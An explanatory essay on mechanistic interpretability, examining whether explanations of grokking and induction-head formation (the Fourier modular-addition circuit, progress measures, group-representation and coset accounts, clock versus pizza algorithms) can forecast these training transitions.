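# Mechanistic explanations of grokking and induction heads, and whether they predict anything

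## Grokking, induction heads and what counts as a prediction

Grokking and the formation of induction heads are two abrupt changes that researchers have observed in neural networks during training. In grokking, a network begins, rather suddenly, to answer correctly on examples it wasn't trained on, long after it memorised its training examples. Induction heads are small components of language models that continue a pattern already present in the text. They form within a short period early in training, when the model also becomes much better at using earlier parts of the text. Both are standard cases in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computation a trained network performs by examining its internal parts, and both have been explained in unusual detail. Researchers developed these explanations after observing the changes, and it is less clear how much the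 explanations could have predicted beforehand.

### Training in brief

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training adjusts them using a training set, a collection of inputs paired with correct answers. The researcher holds back a second collection, the test set (many papers call it the validation set), to check whether the network has learned something general or only memorised the training set. For each possible answer, the network computes a raw score called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The loss measures how wrong those probabilities are. For one example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, so it is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The logarithm here is natural, so the loss is measured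 in nats.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step calculates which direction to move the parameters to reduce the loss on a batch of training examples, then moves them slightly that way. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Two runs with otherwise identical settings differ somewhat if they use different seeds, because the seed is a number that determines the parameters' random starting values.

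Many researchers add weight decay, a penalty that keeps the parameters small. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, write the total that training minimises as

L = L_data + (α/2)·‖θ‖²

where L_data is the loss on the training examples, ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the parameters and α sets the strength of the penalty. The two terms pull against each other. Even when every training answer is right, larger logits make the answers more confident and lower the first term, but larger logits usually require larger parameters, which raise the second. A network with perfect training accuracy can therefore go on changing inside.

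Both observations come from transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words or other symbols) and processes it in layers, each containing several attention heads. At every position, an attention head computes how much weight to give each earlier token and moves information from those tokens to the current position.

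### The first report of grokking

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters to fill in arithmetic tables. Their best-known example is division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96 as hours do on a clock. Each number was a separate symbol, so nothing in the input showed the network that 5 comes after 4. The team trained the network on a random half of the table and tested it on the other half.

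Training accuracy came close to perfect in fewer than 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely changed until about 100,000 steps and reached the same level only near 1,000,000. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before it began to fall. If the run had been stopped when training accuracy levelled off, it would have looked like plain memorisation.

Power and colleagues designed that run to show how late generalisation can begin, so they switched off weight decay and extended training to a million steps. Most of their experiments used weight decay and stopped at 100,000 steps. The delay also depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, each 1 per cent cut in training data increased the number of steps needed to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent when the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of the table. With plenty of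 data, the training and test curves rise roughly together, and there is little or no grokking. On a few operations, the network did not generalise within the step limit even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

Later work defines the delay numerically. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) defines it as the number of epochs between training accuracy first reaching 99 per cent and validation accuracy first reaching 98 per cent. Other papers use different thresholds. The choice matters because it determines when grokking is said to happen, and any claim to have predicted grokking depends on that timing.

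### The first report of the induction-head phase change

The second observation came from language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked in-context learning in 34 transformers at the AI company Anthropic as they trained. In-context learning means getting better at a task by using information in the prompt, with no change to the parameters. The researchers measured it by comparing a model's loss on the 500th token of a text with its loss on the 50th. The gap is wider when the model benefits more from the extra context.

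Early in training the gap was under 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens it widened to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. At 0.4 nats, the probability the model gives the correct token is, on a geometric average, about one and a half times as high late in the text as early on. For large models this window covers perhaps 1 to 2 per cent of training. The change is big enough to show in the ordinary training loss, which briefly falls more steeply and leaves a visible bump in the curve. The formation of induction heads is therefore visible in the training curve as it happens, whereas training accuracy shows no sign of grokking during the long wait before it.

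Certain attention heads changed in the same window. Olsson and colleagues fed the models a random string of tokens twice in a row. Because the string is random, the model cannot have learned it in training and has to find the pattern from the context. An induction head reading a token in the second copy attends to whatever followed that token in the first copy and raises its logit. The prefix-matching score measures only the attention. Single-layer transformers never developed induction heads and showed neither the jump in in-context learning nor the bump.

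A passage from *Harry Potter* shows the change in a model's predictions of single words. After the transition, the model was better at completing "Dursleys" when the name was repeated. It was worse at predicting "Potter" the first time "Mrs Potter" appeared, because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Olsson and colleagues were careful about what this coincidence proves. They had only about 15 snapshots of training for their larger models, and with so few, two changes can easily seem simultaneous. They also raised the possibility that the models learned at that moment to chain layers together, and that this led to both induction heads and other useful mechanisms.

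### Five things an account can do

An account of grokking or the formation of induction heads can gain support in five ways. Philosophers of science dispute how much more a successful prediction should count than a good fit to known facts, but however that is settled, each of the five requires something different of the account.

The least demanding kind of prediction is fitting an event that is already known. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, and its test accuracy rose sharply after around 10,000 epochs. They identified the algorithm the finished network used and built from it two measures that improve steadily before the jump. Both fit the event closely, but they could compute them only after studying the finished network to learn which parts carried out the algorithm.

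An account can also retrodict, meaning that it yields a result that was already reported but wasn't used to build the account. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) traced grokking to the overall size of the parameters. It proposed that solutions that generalise lie near a certain size, and that a network whose parameters start out too large first memorises the training data, then its parameters slowly shrink towards that size. This implies that generalisation fails below a minimum amount of training data, and Power and colleagues had already seen time to generalise climb steeply as the data ran short. Retrodiction is some evidence for an account, since the account might have implied the opposite. But the evidence is limited because the researchers knew the result and could have adjusted the account to fit it without quite noticing.

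Predicting a new behaviour in the same setting removes that worry. Varma and colleagues reasoned that memorising requires a larger parameter size with every added example, while a general rule requires the same size however many examples there are. Below some critical dataset size, then, memorising should require the smaller parameter size. A network that has already grokked should therefore lose its ability to generalise if training continues on a small enough part of the data. They knew of no earlier report of this. When they ran the experiment, test accuracy collapsed, an effect they named ungrokking.

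A harder test is to predict what will happen in a different network or task. Liu and colleagues used their account to produce grokking on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images on which networks do not normally grok. They had to cut the training set from 60,000 images to 1,000 and start with inflated weights, so the result shows that the account applies beyond arithmetic, not that grokking is common there. Olsson and colleagues tested their account by changing the architecture. An induction head needs information about the preceding token, which an earlier layer normally supplies. If one-layer transformers lack in-context learning for this reason, a one-layer model with that information built in should show the jump, and it did.

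The last kind of prediction is a forecast, a claim made during a training run about whether or when the event will happen in that run. Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, reported that certain slow oscillations in the loss during the first few epochs indicate that a run will grok if training goes on for long enough, but this doesn't predict when. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, give a formula that uses the number of texts per training step and the length of each text to predict when induction heads will form. It is impressive that the formula can be applied before training starts, but it is a borderline case of a forecast because it uses no information from the run itself and so gives the same answer for every run with the same settings.

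Aoyama and colleagues obtained the formula's constants by fitting a curve to earlier runs, not by deriving them from how induction heads work. So a forecast can succeed with little explanation behind it. A detailed explanation can also do well on all the other tests without producing a forecast. The following sections apply these five tests to each account.

### Lead time and false alarms

Forecasts need more bookkeeping than the other four because judging one takes at least two figures, the lead time (the number of steps between the alarm and the event) and some count of false alarms. A rule that raises an alarm at the first step of every training run never misses a case of grokking and gives the longest possible warning, but it is worthless because it also raises the alarm for runs that never grok. A rule that waits until test accuracy is already climbing is almost always right, but its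 alarm comes too late to be useful as a warning.

Financial markets provide a real example close to the first of these rules. *Lack of Critical Slowing Down Suggests that Financial Meltdowns Are Not Critical* reports that price variability rose before every known crash it examined, but that seven other strong rises were not followed by a crash. The signal would therefore seem perfect to someone who looked only at the crashes.

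Weather services have kept such accounts for years. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) lists the targets for US tornado warnings: an average lead time of at least 13 minutes, at least 72 per cent of tornado activity covered by a warning, and no more than 71 per cent of warnings false. Any stretch of tornado track without a warning counts as zero lead time, so forecasters cannot improve their average by not issuing warnings for difficult storms.

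Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, kept a similar record for grokking. They fitted a simple model to the recent course of training and raised an alarm when training departed from that model by some multiple of the run's normal error. They then tested the rule on 17 new runs, five that grokked and twelve that did not.

| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs caught (of 5) | False alarms (of 12) | Median lead time |
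|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times normal error | 5 | 11 | 1,774 steps |
| 10 times, sustained over two windows | 4 | 6 | 1,068 steps |
| 20 times normal error | 2 | 3 | not reported |

The loosest threshold detects the most cases and gives the longest warning, but it also goes off in nearly every run where nothing happens. Wang and colleagues chose the middle threshold. There were only five positive cases, and the lead time, averaged over successful alarms only, has an uncertainty range of 142 to 2,426 steps. On another set of seeds, the same threshold produced almost no alarms of any kind.

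The Weather Service divides false alarms by the number of warnings, while Wang and colleagues divide them by the number of runs in which no event occurred. The loosest threshold in the table raised 16 alarms, of which 11 (69 per cent) were false, which would meet the tornado target. But it also raised false alarms on 92 per cent of the runs that did not grok. The 69 per cent figure is that low only because grokking was common in this sample. If one run in a hundred grokked, about 99 of every hundred alarms under the same rule would be false.

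Counting false alarms requires runs in which the event never happens, and with grokking it is surprisingly hard to tell which runs those are. Wang and colleagues trained for at most 6,000 steps. Power and colleagues' division run without weight decay would have counted as a failure if stopped at 6,000 steps, and very probably at 100,000. Some alarms that look false may therefore only be early. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), a single-author preprint on small models, addresses this by separating runs that would gain the ability with more training from runs in which it cannot form. Howe created runs of the second kind on purpose, for instance by training models on an artificial language without repetitions, so that they had nothing from which to learn an induction head.

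The same preprint most clearly illustrates why lead time needs its own column. Howe trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their seed and compared two ways of predicting when induction heads would form. One was based on the previous-token head, a simpler attention head that induction heads depend on, and the other on the training loss. Both ranked the 30 runs by timing equally well, with a rank correlation of 0.977, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The signal from the previous-token head came a median of 975 steps before induction heads formed, about 15 per cent of the run. The signal from the loss came 50 steps before, when the change was already in progress, and Howe calls that a "nowcast".

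## The modular-addition circuit and the progress measures derived from it

Nanda and colleagues worked out the most detailed explanation of grokking, for their network that adds numbers modulo 113. The evidence for the algorithm they found is strong, but the algorithm's use for prediction is far more limited.

### How the network adds

The network reads three tokens, a, b and an equals sign, and computes a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. An embedding table turns each number into a list of 128 values. Four attention heads then move information about a and b to the position of the equals sign, where 512 neurons process it further. A final set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into logits. Nanda and colleagues trained the network with weight decay for 40,000 epochs on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and tested it on the rest.

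Addition modulo p is equivalent to rotation round a circle. If the numbers from 0 to p − 1 are equally spaced round the circle, with a at an angle of 2πa/p, then turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b gives the angle for a + b modulo p, because adding p is a full turn. Consecutive numbers can also be k steps apart, with a at an angle of 2πka/p, so that counting from 0 to p goes round the circle k times. The whole number k is the frequency.

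The finished network uses a handful of these circles at once, and Nanda and colleagues call their values of k the key frequencies. The calculation has three steps:

1. The embedding table supplies cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p) for the number a, and the same for b, at each key frequency.
2. The attention heads and neurons add the two angles, using the identities cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.
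3. The output weights turn the result back by the angle for each candidate answer c and add up the cosines over the key frequencies.

The logit for candidate c is then approximately

logit(c) = Σₖ αₖ · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where αₖ is the weight of frequency k. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because the remaining angle is then a whole number of turns.

The network has only 113 possible input numbers, so the embedding can store their sines and cosines as a table. Adding the angles is harder, because the identities require multiplying a function of a by a function of b, and most operations in a network are sums. Attention can multiply because the weight a head gives to a token depends on a and b, and this weight multiplies the information the head carries over, which also depends on them. Two of the four heads contribute products in this way, and the other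 two mostly amplify the embedding.

### Why one frequency is not enough

For example, 3 + 5 modulo 7 is 1. With k = 1, each step round the circle is about 51.4 degrees, so 3 is at 154.3 degrees and 5 is at 257.1. These angles add up to 411.4 degrees, which is one full turn plus 51.4 degrees, the position of 1. The network uses only the sines and cosines of the angles. The product of the two cosines is 0.20 and the product of the two sines is −0.42, so the identity gives 0.20 − (−0.42) = 0.62, which is the cosine of 51.4 degrees.

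The logits for all seven candidates, with every weight αₖ set to 1, are as follows.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **1** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the right answer scores 0.38 higher than the closest wrong answers, 0 and 2. With both frequencies, it scores 1.60 higher than they do. Some of that increase comes from having two terms, but doubling the weight of k = 1 would give a lead of only 0.75. The rest arises because the wrong answers that score highest at one frequency score low at the other: these are 0 and 2 at k = 1, and 4 and 5 at k = 2.

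The problem is much worse modulo 113, where any single frequency gives the right answer a lead of about 0.0015. To turn that into a confident answer, the network would have to multiply it by several thousand. That would take large weights, which weight decay penalises. The main network in the study uses five frequencies. If these are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next-highest answer about 2.6.

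### Evidence for the algorithm

Neel Nanda, the paper's lead author, said on the AXRP podcast that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he saw what the network was doing. He then spent another week or two refining the idea. He stressed that the algorithm was not obvious in advance, although he knew of a researcher at DeepMind who had come up with it independently.

The main tool was the Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies and measures the size of each. For numbers modulo 113 there are 56 distinct frequencies. Only six had appreciable size in the embedding table, whereas a table of arbitrary values would have spread over all 56. Later parts of the network made significant use of five of the six, the key frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency, reproduced the weights from the neurons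 to the logits with an error of less than 0.55 per cent.

The activations (the values the network computes for particular inputs) also matched. Along each of the ten directions, the neurons' combined output should be proportional to the sine or cosine of 2πk(a + b)/113, and that function accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of its variation. The formula for the logits, with five fitted weights, accounted for 95 per cent of the variation across more than 1.4 million logits.

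A good fit does not prove that the network relies on these waves, so Nanda and colleagues also removed parts of the logits and measured the change in loss. Removing any one of the key frequencies raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70 per cent, from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 7.2 × 10⁻⁸. The network was already answering correctly, so this improvement has no practical importance, but it suggests that the rest of the logits was noise. When they instead deleted the ten directions from the neurons' output, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 that would result from giving all 113 answers the same probability.

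This explanation is about as complete as any given for a neural network, though it accounts for the logits better than for individual neurons. Of the 512 neurons, 433 (about 85 per cent) closely followed a simple function of a single frequency. Four more networks, trained with other seeds, used the same algorithm with different key frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53.

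### Restricted loss, excluded loss and the three phases

The two progress measures apply these removals to the network at successive points in training. Restricted loss is the loss after removing everything except what the algorithm accounts for, which is a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It estimates how well the generalising circuit would perform without interference from the rest of the network.

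Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after only the key frequencies are removed. A memorising circuit should be spread thinly over all the frequencies, so removing a few should barely affect it, whereas the generalising circuit should stop working. A low excluded loss therefore indicates that the network relies on memorisation for the training examples, and a high one indicates that it has come to depend on the Fourier algorithm. Nanda admitted on AXRP that the assumption about memorisation is not entirely obvious, since a memorising circuit could happen to use the same frequencies, but he thought it was probably fine in practice.

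In the main run the two measures, together with the ordinary losses, divide training into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

Training loss stays flat throughout the 8,000 epochs of circuit formation, even though the network changes how it answers the training examples. Test accuracy jumps only during cleanup, once the generalising circuit is largely in place. Before that, the memorising circuit adds so much noise to the logits for unseen pairs that the network does worse on them than random guessing. During cleanup, weight decay shrinks the memorising circuit and the noise it adds, because the generalising circuit fits the data with smaller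 weights.

The last two phases, circuit formation and cleanup, are not cleanly separated. Restricted loss keeps falling during cleanup, so the generalising circuit must still be improving then. Nanda said on the AXRP podcast that the distinction was "not perfectly pure".

Excluded loss also matched the outcome of a run without weight decay. The network did not grok and its excluded loss did not rise, which suggests that the generalising circuit never formed. Nanda and colleagues concluded that their networks need weight decay or some other form of regularisation. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, also led to grokking, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Power and colleagues had seen grokking without weight decay, but only after well over 100,000 steps, so a network that failed to grok within 40,000 epochs may only have needed more training.

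It is still unclear why test loss drops so suddenly if the generalising circuit grows gradually and the memorising circuit fades gradually. Nanda said on AXRP that the paper had not explained this rigorously, and he offered some guesses. Removing part of the memorising circuit may make the rest less useful, so cleanup accelerates. Quirks of the optimiser, the particular version of gradient descent used in training, may sharpen the change. Or the parts of any circuit may reinforce one another as they form, so that circuits in general tend to appear quickly. Forecasting when test accuracy will jump would require knowing which of these guesses is right and roughly how strong the effect is.

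### Could the measures have predicted the jump?

Both measures require the key frequencies, which Nanda and colleagues read from the output weights of the finished network. They then calculated the measures for earlier points in training. Someone watching a new run at epoch 5,000 would not know which frequencies to keep and which to remove, and there are about 3.8 million ways to choose five frequencies from 56. A list from an earlier run would not help, because the frequencies change with the seed.

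Nanda and colleagues partly answer this objection in a footnote. Instead of removing all the key frequencies together, one could compute excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value, which requires no information from the end of the run. They report that the resulting curves are broadly similar but do not show them. The method still assumes that the network will use a Fourier algorithm, which they discovered by analysing a fully trained network. After that discovery, anyone training another network on modular addition could reasonably make the assumption in advance. The objection is stronger for an ability that has never appeared before, because nobody knows what circuit to look for.

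Timing is a bigger problem. In all five seeds, memorisation was complete by around epoch 1,400, but the later phases ended at different times. The moment when excluded loss starts to rise is therefore a poor guide to when test accuracy will jump. The speed of the rise might be a better guide, but the paper gives no level of either measure at which the jump should occur. The authors acknowledge that they lack "a general notion of criticality" that would let them predict the timing. They also describe the measures as specific to small networks on one task.

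Nanda and colleagues also do not report how often the progress measures falsely signal that grokking is coming. They could have tested this on the networks trained on 10 or 20 per cent of the pairs, which did not grok within 40,000 epochs, but they report only the ordinary training and test losses for those networks.

When Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, asked whether the work helps anyone foresee a rapid change, Nanda agreed that the measures have no threshold and that building them required the final circuit. He also described an informal attempt at a forecast, in which he reduced the logits from all the saved snapshots to the two directions in which they varied most and extrapolated the run's path along them. When he calculated those directions from the whole of training, the method predicted from epoch 8,000 that grokking would happen at epoch 11,000, and it happened at 10,500, as he recalled.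 The method failed when he calculated the directions using only the data available by epoch 8,000. He called it "an incredibly hacky mess" and warned that he might be misremembering it, so it is at most a hint that the earlier data contain enough information to predict grokking.

Nanda and colleagues suggest that a task will show grokking only if it needs an ability that tends to form abruptly, the network is trained with some form of regularisation (such as weight decay), and the training set is small enough to favour memorising at first but large enough to favour the general solution in the end. They tested this on three other tasks: adding five-digit numbers, continuing repeated sequences, and picking out a distinctive token from a string. When the network saw fresh random examples at every step, training and test loss fell abruptly and together. When they limited the training set to 700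 examples for addition and 512 for the other two, all three networks grokked. The network that continues repeated sequences does so by forming induction heads, so the same ability can arrive with or without grokking's long delay, depending on the amount of data.

These results extend the account to new tasks, although the authors present them as confirmation without saying whether the hypothesis preceded them. Neither the Fourier algorithm nor the two progress measures contributed to these results. The hypothesis behind them concerns memorising, generalising and the amount of data, and someone could have proposed it without identifying a circuit.

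Nanda and colleagues suggest that if researchers can fully explain only small models, they might use them to decide what to measure in large ones. One example Nanda gave on AXRP was to train a small model on a simplified version of the task and reverse-engineer it. Researchers would then not have to take apart the finished large model, provided that both models learn the same circuit. Howe used previous-token heads to anticipate induction heads in roughly this way, since earlier research had established that induction heads depend on them. Nanda and colleagues also mention measures that need no human understanding of the circuit, or that apply to any task, and say they are cautiously optimistic about all of these approaches.

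### Measures that do not need the key frequencies

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) defined two measures that can be computed from the weights at any point in training. They trained one-layer transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and various polynomials, mostly modulo 97. The measures do not require a list of key frequencies, but they are still based on the assumption that sines and cosines are the right way to describe the weights.

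Fourier frequency density is the share of sine and cosine components that are more than half the size of the largest component of the same type. It falls when a few frequencies come to dominate. The Fourier coefficient ratio divides the smaller of the sine and cosine components at each frequency by the larger, then averages across frequencies. It is near 1 when the two components are similar in size and near 0 when one is much larger.

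The operation determines which measure is informative. In the embedding, frequency density falls for addition and subtraction while the coefficient ratio stays high. For multiplication, the network uses every frequency, so density stays at 1 and the ratio falls. For ab + b, both fall. Furuta and colleagues learned this by comparing networks that had already grokked, and someone studying an unfamiliar operation would not know beforehand which measure to watch.

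Neither measure gives much warning. Furuta and colleagues report that the bend in the relevant curve almost coincides with the point where test accuracy levels off. Frequency density probably moves late because it measures how strongly the weights concentrate on a few frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found that this concentration increases slowly through the first two phases and then sharply during cleanup, when test accuracy jumps. Excluded loss moves much earlier because it measures what the network relies on, whether or not the weights have become concentrated.

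The close match in timing is also partly a result of tuning, because Furuta and colleagues chose one half as the cut-off for frequency density after comparing it with other values. With lower cut-offs, the measure began to fall only after test accuracy had reached 100 per cent, and with higher ones it fell too soon.

Frequency density did stay flat in some networks that failed to generalise, including those trained on a² + ab + b². The measure is useful for describing what a successful network has learned, but test accuracy shows about as early which networks have succeeded. Frequency density could also miss a success. The networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with dropout generalised almost perfectly, yet their embeddings did not concentrate on a few frequencies.

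Furuta and colleagues also tried restricted loss on subtraction, where the trigonometric identities differ from those for addition only in a sign. For addition, keeping only the key frequencies halved the loss, much as Nanda and colleagues had found. For subtraction, it raised the loss from about 10⁻⁷ to 0.71, because the network also used information at other frequencies and in parts of the logits that the Fourier description leaves out. A loss of 0.71 corresponds to a probability of about one half for the right answer, so anyone tracking the network by restricted loss would have thought it had only half learned a task it had mastered.

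## Whether the account carries over to other networks and tasks

Other researchers have extended the Fourier account well beyond subtraction, to operations on things other than numbers, to networks built differently, and to questions that require chaining two facts. Each extension tests a prediction that networks nobody had yet examined would contain a similar circuit.

### From addition to other groups

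Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. Another example is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two elements means carrying out one rearrangement and then the other. The sines and cosines in the original algorithm describe turns round a circle, which give the same result in either order, so they cannot be enough for S₅, where the order matters.

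*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a general algorithm that includes the one for addition as a special case. The algorithm uses representations. A representation assigns a matrix (a square grid of numbers) to every element of the group, so that multiplying the matrices of two elements gives the matrix of their combination. For modular addition, these are 2 × 2 matrices that rotate the plane, with a different representation for each frequency k. S₅ has a "sign" representation, which assigns +1 to rearrangements that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. It also has a "standard" representation made of 4 × 4 matrices.

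Given a and b, the network looks up their matrices, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c. The score for c is the sum of the final matrix's diagonal entries. This sum is greatest when c is right, because the matrices then cancel to leave the identity matrix, which changes nothing it multiplies. For rotations, the score is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), twice the cosine that Nanda and colleagues had found.

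The algorithm predicts specific patterns in the logits. In one network trained on S₅, the patterns for two representations, sign and standard, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits, and keeping only those patterns lowered the test loss by 70 per cent. Chughtai and colleagues then trained networks of two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and concluded that all of them used the algorithm. But in their transformers trained on addition modulo 118, keeping only the components that the algorithm describes raised the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.26, which fits that conclusion poorly. These losses are averages over four seeds, so a single unusual network may be responsible for the increase. Furuta and colleagues later found a similar result for subtraction.

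Another prediction failed. Chughtai and colleagues expected that networks would tend to learn simple representations, and they measured simplicity by matrix size. For S₅, they therefore expected networks to learn nothing larger than 4 × 4, and the selection between the two representations of that size to be arbitrary. Across 50 seeds, networks often learned 5 × 5 representations. They also learned the standard representation more often than the other 4 × 4 one, even though the other performs better with weights of the same size. The number of representations learned also varied between seeds. Networks therefore seem to use circuits from a common family, but examining one network does not reveal which of those circuits the next will use.

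The two progress measures worked on S₅ too and showed the same three phases, but computing them still requires knowing which representations the finished network uses. In the main network, the sign representation appeared around epoch 250 and the standard one around epoch 50,000. Another run grokked in two stages because it learned different representations at different times.

### Representations or cosets?

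In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network on the same task but came to a different conclusion. They found no sign that the networks multiply matrices, apart from the simple case of +1 and −1. They found instead that each neuron gave nearly the same value to all the rearrangements in a block, and that these blocks were cosets.

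A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group, and its cosets are shifted copies of it. Under addition modulo 6, {0, 3} is a subgroup because adding any two of its members gives 0 or 3. Shifting it by 1 and by 2 gives the cosets {1, 4} and {2, 5}. In S₅, the 24 rearrangements that leave the first object in place form a subgroup, and one of its cosets is the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to fifth place.

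A typical neuron checks whether the combined rearrangement moves the first object to fifth place. The first rearrangement moves that object to some place j, and the second moves whatever is in some place k to fifth place, so this happens exactly when j = k. The neuron adds two values. The first is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on k, and the second depends on j in the same way but with the signs reversed, so they cancel when j = k. Of the 25 combinations, 5 give zero, 10 give a positive sum and 10 a negative one. These neurons pass on positive sums and turn negative ones into zero (ReLU), so each needs a partner with the signs reversed. When either of the pair fires, the network can rule out the 24 answers that move the first object to fifth place. Neurons for other objects and places rule out more, until one answer is left.

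Stander and colleagues found that more than 99 per cent of the neurons in 228 networks were, by their measure, at least partly concentrated on cosets, and the vast majority almost perfectly. In the run they show, though, the concentration appears abruptly just as the loss on unseen examples becomes small, so it is a poor early warning of generalisation.

They also tested predictions derived from the account. If all that matters is whether a neuron's two inputs cancel, reversing the sign of both should leave accuracy intact, while reversing only one should ruin it. Accuracy was 100 per cent with both signs reversed and 0 with only one reversed. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which makes negative sums positive, should improve performance because each neuron would then also perform its partner's function. With this change, the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³.

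These predictions succeeded, but their success does not distinguish the coset mechanism from other mechanisms. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) repeated the interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset mechanism and found effects in the same direction.

### Comparing explanations by what they can prove

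Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter comparison, based on the idea that a good explanation of a network should make it quicker to prove how accurate the network is. They wrote programs that use an explanation to build an idealised version of the network and calculate how far the correct answer's logit exceeds the others. The programs then limit how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the gap is larger than the possible difference, the real network must answer correctly. The baseline is to try all 14,400 pairs of inputs, which establishes the accuracy on S₅ without any understanding of the network. The guarantee remains valid even if the explanation is wrong, though it may then be weak.

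The program based on cosets guaranteed an accuracy of 0 per cent for all 100 networks trained on S₅. Knowing that a neuron treats all members of a coset alike does not determine which values it gives them, so the guarantee had to cover the worst case. Chughtai and colleagues' account does not specify how the neurons multiply the matrices, and it yielded no useful guarantee either.

Wu and colleagues' explanation combines the two. The matrices of a representation move points in space, and for some sets of points they only swap the points with one another. In the standard representation of S₅, one such set is five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these points, one for each input, so a complete circuit needs at least 5 × 5 = 25 neurons. The program based on this explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks,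 in about a third of the time it took to check every pair of inputs. It gave no guarantee for most of the other networks.

Both earlier readings therefore still hold as descriptions of single neurons, and all the networks Wu and colleagues examined had both properties. Only the combined explanation has passed the test as an account of how the neurons work together, and it passed for only about half the networks. Many of the networks that failed differed from this explanation in ways the team could identify. Some had larger weights and a higher loss, as if training had settled on a worse solution. The team also warns that a weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation, because turning an informal idea into a program involves further choices.

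The combined explanation also accounts for the preference that Chughtai and colleagues had not expected. The less popular 4 × 4 representation needs at least ten points, and so 100 neurons instead of 25. Ranking all the representations by the smallest number of points they need gives the same order as ranking them by how often networks learn them. This is a retrodiction, since the frequencies were already published, but researchers could easily use the same method to predict the order for a group that nobody has tried.

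### Clocks and pizzas

Even on modular addition, a small change to the network can lead to a different algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention and used the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong's team call the clock. In the other, they fixed the attention weights, so attention could not multiply a function of one input by a function of the other. This network still placed the numbers on circles but then used an algorithm they named the pizza.

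The clock adds two angles, while the pizza averages two points. On a twelve-hour dial, 12 + 2 and 6 + 8 both make 2. The midpoint between 12 and 2 lies towards 1 o'clock and the midpoint between 6 and 8 lies towards 7, so both are on the line through 1 and 7. Every sum has its own line, and the network works out the sum from the line that the midpoint is on. This fails for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoint is the centre of the dial, where all the lines cross. The logit for each frequency is

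|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

where the first factor, which the clock lacks, shrinks as a and b approach opposite points.

The pizza formula implies that a pizza network reduced to a single circle should fail at particular differences between a and b. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the network with fixed attention to one circle, its accuracy dropped to zero at specific differences, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the fixed-attention network's logits for each of three circles. The clock formula accounted for 75 per cent, which a researcher who knew only of the clock might have taken for a rough success.

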